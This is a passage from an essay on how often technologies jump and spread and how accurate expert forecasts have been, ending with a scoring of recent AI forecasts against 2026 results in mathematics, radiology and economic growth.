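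Mental health care is the exception. Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase for specialties*, found that from 2021 to mid-2024 telehealth accounted for 43.8% of older Medicare patients' visits to psychiatrists and psychologists, compared with 9.1% in a group that included primary care and 5.3% in a group made up largely of surgical specialties, eye care and foot care. A psychiatrist mainly needs to talk to the patient, while an eye doctor has to look into the eye, however much practice either has with video calls.

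Payment rules also affect these numbers. Medicare's administrators do not support permanent coverage of telehealth for conditions other than mental illness, according to HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026). Clinics may therefore be reluctant to invest in a service that Medicare could stop paying for. But the pandemic rules covered every specialty, and the gap between specialties is still so large that the nature of the work probably matters more.

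### Accidents as adverse shocks

A shock can also stop a technology. The usual example is nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which gets too much of the blame for ending the country's reactor programme. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Construction costs and interest rates were rising. The 1973 oil shock, which prompted France to launch its reactor programme, also helped to end the American one by slowing the growth of electricity demand. After the accident, regulators demanded expensive changes to reactors still under construction. Even so, utilities finished around 50 of them,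 and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% in 1980 to 19% in 1990.

Construction began on more than 40 reactors worldwide in 1976. The yearly number fell by half or more by the early 1980s, before the Chernobyl accident, and to a handful by 1990. Chernobyl probably made this decline steeper. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactor in 1990. France continued to finish the reactors it had ordered.

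Fukushima is the clearest evidence that an accident alone can stop a technology. Japan's 54 reactors had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and by September 2013 all of them were idle. Germany closed eight reactors within months and its last three in 2023. Rising construction costs cannot explain these shutdowns, because the reactors already existed and were cheap to run. But China paused reactor approvals after the accident only until the next year, and it has since built more reactors than any other country.

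The effect of an accident thus depends heavily on how the public and the government respond, and public opposition may matter in the same way for AI. Cost and safety are also hard to separate in the nuclear case. Part of the rise in costs came from stricter safety rules, which governments adopted partly because people already feared an accident.

### Dismissed and favoured technologies

A fair test of expert judgement has to count four kinds of outcome. The table sorts some of the cases by what experts or governments thought beforehand and by what happened.

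| | Became dominant | Did not become dominant |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed** | Hybrid corn in Iowa; mRNA vaccines against Covid-19; solar power, by installed capacity in 2025 | Cold fusion; solar power, as of 1990 |
| **Favoured** | French nuclear power; Brazilian ethanol, as of 1985 | US synthetic fuels; Brazilian ethanol, as of 1995; online shopping's permanent leap |

Solar power and ethanol each appear twice because their classification depends on the date at which they are judged. A historian writing in 1990 would have listed solar among the technologies that experts were right to doubt.

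Lists of famous dismissals draw only on the top left cell. The top right cell probably contains the most technologies, but it has few entries here because most ideas that experts correctly dismiss never attract attention. Cold fusion, the 1989 claim that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, is famous because it made headlines before physicists rejected it. Technologies that experts favoured seldom appear in arguments about whether experts are too pessimistic, because their successes surprise nobody and writers remember their failures as examples of government waste.

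Counting only the dismissed technologies that became dominant can make expert opinion seem uninformative when it is not. Suppose experts dismiss 500 technologies, of which 10 become dominant, and favour 50, of which 15 do. A favoured technology would then be fifteen times as likely to become dominant as a dismissed one (30% against 2%), so the experts' opinions would be very informative. They would also be wrong far more often about the technologies they favoured (35 of 50) than about those they dismissed (10 of 500). Nobody has made such a count for technologies that met a crisis, so the real proportions are unknown.

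In nearly all the failures described here, the old option came back before the new one could beat it without help. Oil got cheap again, and shops and clinics reopened. Neither enthusiasm nor spending distinguishes the failures from the successes. Congress allotted more to synthetic fuels than Operation Warp Speed spent on vaccines. The technologies that lasted had usually gained something that outlasted the crisis, such as reactors that France had already paid for or shops that had already joined a payment network. Telehealth gained new rules and millions of experienced users, but it stayed marginal wherever a doctor has to examine the patient in person.

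## How often progress jumps and how long adoption usually takes

No one has counted the dismissed technologies that met a crisis, but researchers have measured how often performance jumps, how accurate old forecasts were and how long technologies take to spread.

The main count of jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. The group looked for *discontinuities*, or jumps in a performance trend, and measured each by how many years of earlier progress it equaled. Kokotajlo worked on this survey, and its main findings date from 2020.

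### Choosing and measuring the trends

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the strength of chess programs. Because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, their results are roughly an upper limit on how often technology trends in general jump.

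Records for the speed of crossing the Atlantic show how AI Impacts measures a discontinuity. The fastest liner averaged 11.0 knots in 1841 and 26.1 knots in 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across, in a converted bomber, at 106 knots. That gain of 80 knots equals about 361 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts subtracts the ten years since the previous record and reports a discontinuity of 351 years.

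That figure assumes that speed had been rising along a straight line. If speed had instead been growing by a constant percentage, about 1.3% a year, the same flight would have been only about 101 years ahead of the trend. The researchers chose between the two trends by judging which fitted the earlier data better.

They called a jump *large* if it equalled at least a hundred years of progress, and *robust* if it clearly departed from an established trend. Their 63 events divide as follows:

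| Size of jump | Clear departure from the trend? | Events |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 years | Yes | 10 |
| 10 to 100 years | Yes | 5 |
| At least 10 years | No, because the earlier trend was too short or noisy | 48 |

Grace (2020), who led the work, lists the ten. The oldest is the Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables date from the 19th century. The other six are the Paris Gun of 1918, Alcock and Brown's flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

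About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or about 1% per decade. A person following fifty independent trends for ten years would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. The true rate for modern technology may be higher, because some trends include thousands of years of ancient history with little data.

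Neither of the two AI trends jumped by as much as ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that being four years ahead of trend in 2008 was unusual. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead, though there were just two years of earlier contest results for comparison.

### Why some trends jump

The Atlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because it reflected several years of steady progress in aircraft speed all at once. The Wrights' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best liner of 1909, but it could not fly far. Aircraft kept getting faster for sixteen years without affecting the record, until one could cover the distance.

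The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. By Grace's rough calculation, the shortest Atlantic crossing needs a speed of about 7,000 knots, when the fastest aircraft in the military record had reached 288. Anyone following the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Solar power's rise in Pakistan could have been predicted in the same way, by following its price.

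Other jumps came more from what somebody wanted to build than from better technology. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and no one built a larger ship for about four decades. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and accepted a small shell and a barrel that wore out quickly in exchange for range. In the survey, trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

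Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a jump. Record temperatures for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress than before the jump.

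### What counts as progress

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in the survey when measured by explosive power per kilogram, but perhaps no jump by another measure. From gunpowder to the best explosive of 1942, power per kilogram doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, or about once every 600 years. The first nuclear weapons then added more than eleven doublings (Grace, 2015), or nearly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

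Explosive power per dollar hardly changed, if it improved at all. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is shared among the first nine bombs. A ton of actual TNT cost about $10,500. All three figures are in 2014 dollars, and the TNT price dates from 1920 and leaves out the rest of the bomb. The atomic bomb did, however, let a general destroy a city with one aircraft, which was entirely new.

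More surprisingly, penicillin caused no sudden drop in US deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. The largest departure from the trend, equal to about five years of progress, came around 1940, before the drug was available.

Before penicillin, doctors already had a treatment for syphilis that worked. AI Impacts cites a 1962 medical review that reported that arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of patients who completed the course. But treatment took about a year and could be toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Penicillin took about eight days and cured around 85% at first. Among patients who began treatment, the share cured may have risen from under a quarter to over four-fifths. This would be a large improvement in convenience and safety, though the arsenic drugs had also been a dramatic advance over mercury a generation earlier.

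The deaths also fell gradually because finding patients and supplying a drug take time. A measure of the drug itself can jump while a measure of the nation's health does not, so someone forecasting a breakthrough needs to specify which measure they expect to change.

### The first version is usually poor

According to another AI Impacts essay, based largely on the same cases, the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. The first nonstop transatlantic flight, by Alcock and Brown, ended in a crash landing in an Irish bog.

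Engineers trying to do something for the first time sacrifice everything else to that goal. Once they succeed, the features they neglected are easy to improve, and progress is often fast. Telecommunications performance doubled about every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards.

This pattern helps explain why sensible people dismiss a technology. They often describe the first version accurately but underestimate how quickly it will improve. The essay covers only technologies that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such dismissals are wrong. Its author had not rigorously tested the essay's four patterns and thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong.

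### How accurate old forecasts were

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that many to come true, which would make them extremely overconfident, but he admits their wording is ambiguous.

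The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, far more than in other fields. He attributes this to long, steady trends in the underlying components, which let forecasters see what would become affordable.

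Larger studies have scored forecasts from many sources. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, checked predictions made at least ten years ahead. Mullins and her team could verify 435 of them, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted time span, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003.

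| Type of forecast | Number checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 435 | 35% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |
| From extending numerical trends (all subjects) | 80 | 48% |
| From asking experts (all subjects) | 61 | 16% |

The advantage of extending trends fits the record of solar power, where a simple experience curve beat the official projections. But nearly all the expert forecasts Mullins scored came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the comparison is partly between that report and the others. Mullins also found that forecasts more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year ones, but the scoring was looser for longer forecasts, allowing an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one.

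*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, did find that longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

Results also depend on how graders define accuracy. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gives forecasts made in the 1990s about weapons in 2020 an average score of 0.76, roughly twice Mullins's success rate for technology. Experts graded how accurate each statement was, a more lenient test than requiring an event to happen near a particular date.

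### Too early or too late?

Mullins found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, and so did Fye and colleagues. This seems to contradict the general impression that technology forecasts are too optimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that impression as mostly true, with computers and mobile phones as exceptions.

Part of the explanation is that an error in timing can be measured only if the event has happened. Human hibernation has not happened, so a forecast of it cannot be counted as, say, forty years too early. Including such failures would make the errors more optimistic overall. The errors in Kahn and Wiener's list are clearly on the optimistic side. The economist John Kay notes that a person extending the trends of the mid-1960s would have greatly overestimated change in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated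 it only in electronics.

These studies also provide little evidence about dismissals, because a list of expected inventions omits those that everyone considered impossible or had not imagined. The scores show that enthusiasts are often wrong too, but they cannot show whether the pessimism about solar power was unusual.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of these exercises, including the one his organisation had paid for. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One 1964 forecast was for "reliable" weather forecasts by some time between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and hardly anyone recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time, so high scores may only reflect easy questions. Most forecasters also had little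 reason to expect anyone to check. The safest lesson from this record is to extend measured trends where they exist and allow for large errors in both directions.

### How long adoption takes

Alcock and Brown's flight put the speed record centuries ahead of its trend but hardly changed how people travelled. Flying boats later carried small numbers of wealthy passengers. Mass travel began with the landplanes of 1945, and 312,000 passengers crossed by air in 1950, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight*. Shipping companies didn't begin to abandon their liner services until the 1950s (*Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*), more than thirty years after Alcock and Brown's flight.

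Delays of this length are normal. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Wide use takes even longer, because the 45 years cover only the time until a country starts using the technology.

Electricity in factories is a well-known example of slow adoption. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories by about 1900, and did not supply half until around 1920, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

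Much of the delay came from the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one section without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners had no reason to scrap an old one that still made money. Productivity in American manufacturing grew unusually fast in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power stations opened.

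Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in *Big tech transitions are slow* that slow adoption is typical of the largest changes. Steam took even longer than electricity. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from mines by 1712, yet in 1800 water wheels still supplied more power to British industry than steam.

Adoption has become faster. Comin and Hobijn found that countries took up newer technologies sooner after their invention than older ones, and that this acceleration began long before computers. In the United States, half of homes had a telephone by 1946, seventy years after its invention, whereas more than half of adults had a smartphone by 2013, six years after the first iPhone.

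Both comparisons exaggerate the change somewhat. Data that end around 2000 can include a technology invented in 1985 only if it spread quickly, because slower ones had not yet spread. The smartphone also relied on mobile networks that companies had been building since about 1980, while telephone companies had to run a wire to every house.

### Why fast adoption tends to come late

Technologies that seem to spread overnight have typically existed for years, as the smartphone had. Most of those in earlier sections also took off more than a decade after the invention or result that made them workable.

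| Technology | Invention or enabling result | Rapid adoption begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn (Iowa) | 1918 | About 1935 | 17 years |
| Passenger flights across the Atlantic | 1919 | 1945 | 26 years |
| Penicillin | 1928 | 1943 | 15 years |
| Synthetic rubber for tyres (US) | About 1930 | 1942 | 12 years |
| mRNA vaccines | 2005 | 2020 | 15 years |

The starting dates are debatable, and choosing earlier ones would lengthen most of the gaps. During those years, engineers and scientists fixed the first version's faults and learned to make it cheaply or in quantity. A war or a pandemic could then speed up the remaining work, which was mostly production and distribution. Adoption can therefore rise suddenly even when the average delay is long, because the average includes the earlier years of development, which didn't make headlines.

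An old technology isn't necessarily ready for rapid adoption. Solar panels were still far too expensive when the 1973 oil shock came, fifteen years after their first use in space. Readiness depends on how much work remains. A forecaster can check this by asking whether the technology already does the job outside the laboratory, what it costs compared with the alternative, and whether users must rebuild anything before they can benefit.

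Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and the first bombs were already useful to the army that ordered them. But a single government wanted them, it needed only a few, and nobody had to redesign a factory or persuade millions of customers. A technology that is valuable in very small numbers can avoid most of the usual delay in adoption.

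## What forecasters expected of AI, and what happened

### Neural networks before and after 2012

Nearly all of today's AI runs on neural networks, which existed for decades before they became dominant. A neural network is a program of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and it learns a task by adjusting the weights to fit examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that the simplest networks cannot learn some easy patterns, and many researchers took this as evidence against the whole approach. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers. Banks used networks designed by Yann LeCun to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

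Most specialists still doubted that larger networks would work on harder problems. They expected training to get stuck on poor solutions, and preferred methods with cleaner mathematics that did well on small sets of examples. Image recognition researchers hand-wrote the programs that detected edges and textures, and used machine learning only for the last step. As late as 2012, reviewers for the field's main conference gave very low marks to a paper by LeCun that reported record accuracy, so he withdrew it.

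These doubts were reasonable in 1995, when computers were slow and labelled photographs were scarce. By 2012 researchers had ImageNet, a public collection of millions of labelled photographs, and could train networks on gaming graphics cards.

In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and an error meant all five were wrong. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, later called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. In 2013 nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks, and by 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%.

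AlexNet's result was a demonstration shock, although it was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. It changed so many minds because everyone had worked on the same photographs under the same rules, and any laboratory could buy the hardware and try the method.

Language researchers had a similar experience when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Mo Putera's Shortform* quotes Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, who recalled that many of the problems his colleagues were working on "just disappeared" in a day.

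### Scoring recent forecasts

Few specialists now doubt that neural networks work, so most forecasts are about how fast they will improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

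| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

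FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but he did not expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. By the end of 2025, within about four months of his forecast, the best score was 40%, already higher than he had predicted for 2026.

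He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one. The faster trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as tiny, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Test scores often follow an S-curve, as the adoption of a technology does.

Todd published his scores in October, before many of the forecasts fell due. A forecast for December can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until December, so early scoring finds more underestimates than overestimates. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. The timing cannot explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it could explain some of the smaller misses.

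Many of these forecasts come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that includes Todd. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys. Fewer than a quarter of its experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and most of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than the heads of AI laboratories predicted. These results support Todd's overall conclusion.

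The panel's results do not always support his ranking of the groups, because superforecasters did not expect the slowest progress on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, all three groups made much the same mistake about the longest software task AI would manage at the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did and nine years earlier than the public did.

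When presenting the panel's early results, the organisers wrongly reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked experts to predict how other panel members would describe progress in that year. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected this, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Company leaders' predictions look less accurate when they are graded strictly on their dates. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that grades well-known predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and found that only one had come true, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It graded as wrong the predictions that AI would write 90% of code, or be smarter than any human, by the end of 2025. Todd, who is more lenient about timing, says that a reader who expected events promised within six months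 to take six to 18 months would have done well. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late misses its deadline but is much closer than one that is decades out.

The most aggressive detailed forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI soon takes over AI research. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed it described, but revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

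These scores cover only short-term questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that hardly any forecasts of artificial general intelligence have come due, so nobody can check how well calibrated those forecasters are.

### The mathematics of 2026

The largest recorded forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when AI would be able to do various tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each.

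In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but AI was still well short of research mathematics. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI could do mathematics at about the level of a contest problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) calls his view obsolete by May.

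That month an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939. Others had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). But in August The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reported that AI had solved only two of the research problems that Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, had collected as a test, and none in the two hardest classes.

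In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe moving fluids. About 10,000 copies of its model worked on it for 88 hours. On 6 October OpenAI published more than 700 papers on 372 other problems. The model had attempted 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

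The figure of 372 includes partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. About 234 solutions were therefore complete, or 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result needed only $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a complete solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

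On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 167-year-old conjecture concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof runs to about 250,000 pages, according to CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026). Mathematicians could check it by computer because Alpöge and Claude had also written it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

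djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four.

Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, but they made up only 21% of the October results, so they are probably not the main explanation. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples accounted for about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by humans over the previous decade.

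### Why so few people expected it

The researchers surveyed in 2024 expected a result of this kind in about 30 years, and it came in less than two. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

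LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer for 2040 was 60%. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the more optimistic experts put it at around 81% and the more pessimistic at around 30%. These answers look better than the 2054 median, partly because the question counted help from AI, which is easier to achieve than a solution by AI alone, and partly because the experts answered after the Olympiad results.

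Forecasters still expected slow progress after the first surprises. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasts still put the proof in 2035. OpenAI had already published an important advance on the problem in October.

Mathematics suited AI better than forecasters realised. A computer can check a proof written in Lean regardless of how it was found, so a company can let a model try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that work. This requires no laboratory, customers or permission. Problems that are extremely hard for people can still have these advantages. The survey respondents may have judged the difficulty of such problems mainly by how long people had failed to solve them.

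The episode also tests Yudkowsky's argument that no event short of advanced AI itself would persuade everybody that it was close. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now say they had always expected such results and name some other feat that would change their minds. This reaction fits Yudkowsky's prediction, although the results did persuade many mathematicians.

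### How mathematicians changed their work and plans

Within months, mathematicians began to change how they worked. The Decoder reports that Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, wrote on X that one day with an OpenAI model had covered routine work that would once have taken weeks. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, twice saw a model solve on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on, which he found "not particularly pleasant". In 2000 he had predicted that computers would become good enough to transform research in pure mathematics within the next hundred years.

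Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers between 17 September and 8 October for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. Some respondents reported large benefits. One said proving a minor result for a paper now took an hour instead of a few days, and others used AI to search the literature or find mistakes in their drafts.

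Others said they had become more secretive and cautious. They avoided well-known conjectures because AI might solve one after they had spent months on it. Some no longer wanted to discuss unfinished work or list open problems at the end of a paper, where a rival could copy them into a chatbot. Several used AI more than they wanted to because colleagues or supervisors expected faster results. The same kind of pressure spread drones through both armies in Ukraine. One respondent said they would gladly follow a field-wide agreement to use less AI.

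About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while only 9% had become more likely to stay, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*. The article also reports that 76% expected AI to make permanent academic jobs harder to get and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

These figures measure intentions, and nobody yet knows how many people will leave. Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the results as rigorous data. They circulated the questionnaire through departments and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone replied before OpenAI's October release, and everyone replied before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

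Mathematicians were more hopeful in July. A reporter interviewed more than 20 of them at their main international congress for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and found many optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. The interviews came before the Navier–Stokes result, and the group included professors with secure jobs. But Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced at the congress that he was joining OpenAI's safety team and said he expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon.

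After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies' use of open problems to test new models could close off lines of research without improving anyone's understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues also signed the letter.

### Radiologists

The best-known error in the other direction is Hinton's 2016 prediction that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists, and that the profession would disappear. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, and Townhall (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

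In a June 2026 interview that Townhall quotes, Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. When AI makes scans cheaper and faster to read, hospitals order more of them. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans, while most radiologists also do other work.

Higher demand alone would probably not have saved radiologists' jobs. Suppose a radiologist's time makes up half the cost of a scan and AI halves that time. The scan becomes 25% cheaper, but hospitals would have to perform twice as many scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Demand rarely doubles after a 25% price cut. Hinton's forecast probably failed more because he misunderstood the job and because hospitals take time to adopt the software.

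Hinton's forecast was more accurate about the technology than about the profession. He says regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, and that AI is now replacing the kind of work his student did.

### Economic growth

In 2025, Todd and most forecasters expected that AI would not yet have changed GDP or employment much, and Todd reports that it has not.

This was an easier forecast than the one about mathematics, since large economies rarely change much within 18 months. It is also consistent with the rapid growth in AI revenue, because $100 billion a year, much of it from customers abroad, is about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Revenue can exceed every forecast and still be too small to show up clearly in GDP.

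The mathematical results have added almost nothing to output either. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI published in October, though he expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them.

Forecasters expect only modest growth even if AI continues to improve. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement) describes a survey in which economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public estimated economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They expected moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Under rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes what seems to be the same survey more dramatically, reporting forecasts of growth at levels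 not seen since the Second World War, but only under the fastest scenarios. These forecasts run to 2030 or later, so the lack of an effect by 2026 does little to confirm them.

### Which questions forecasters underestimated

Forecasters most underestimated AI on self-contained tasks with answers that are quick to check, such as proving theorems and writing programs. Forecasting is another such task. In mid-2025, human professionals beat teams of AI forecasters by about 20 points per question in contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes as too small to distinguish from chance.

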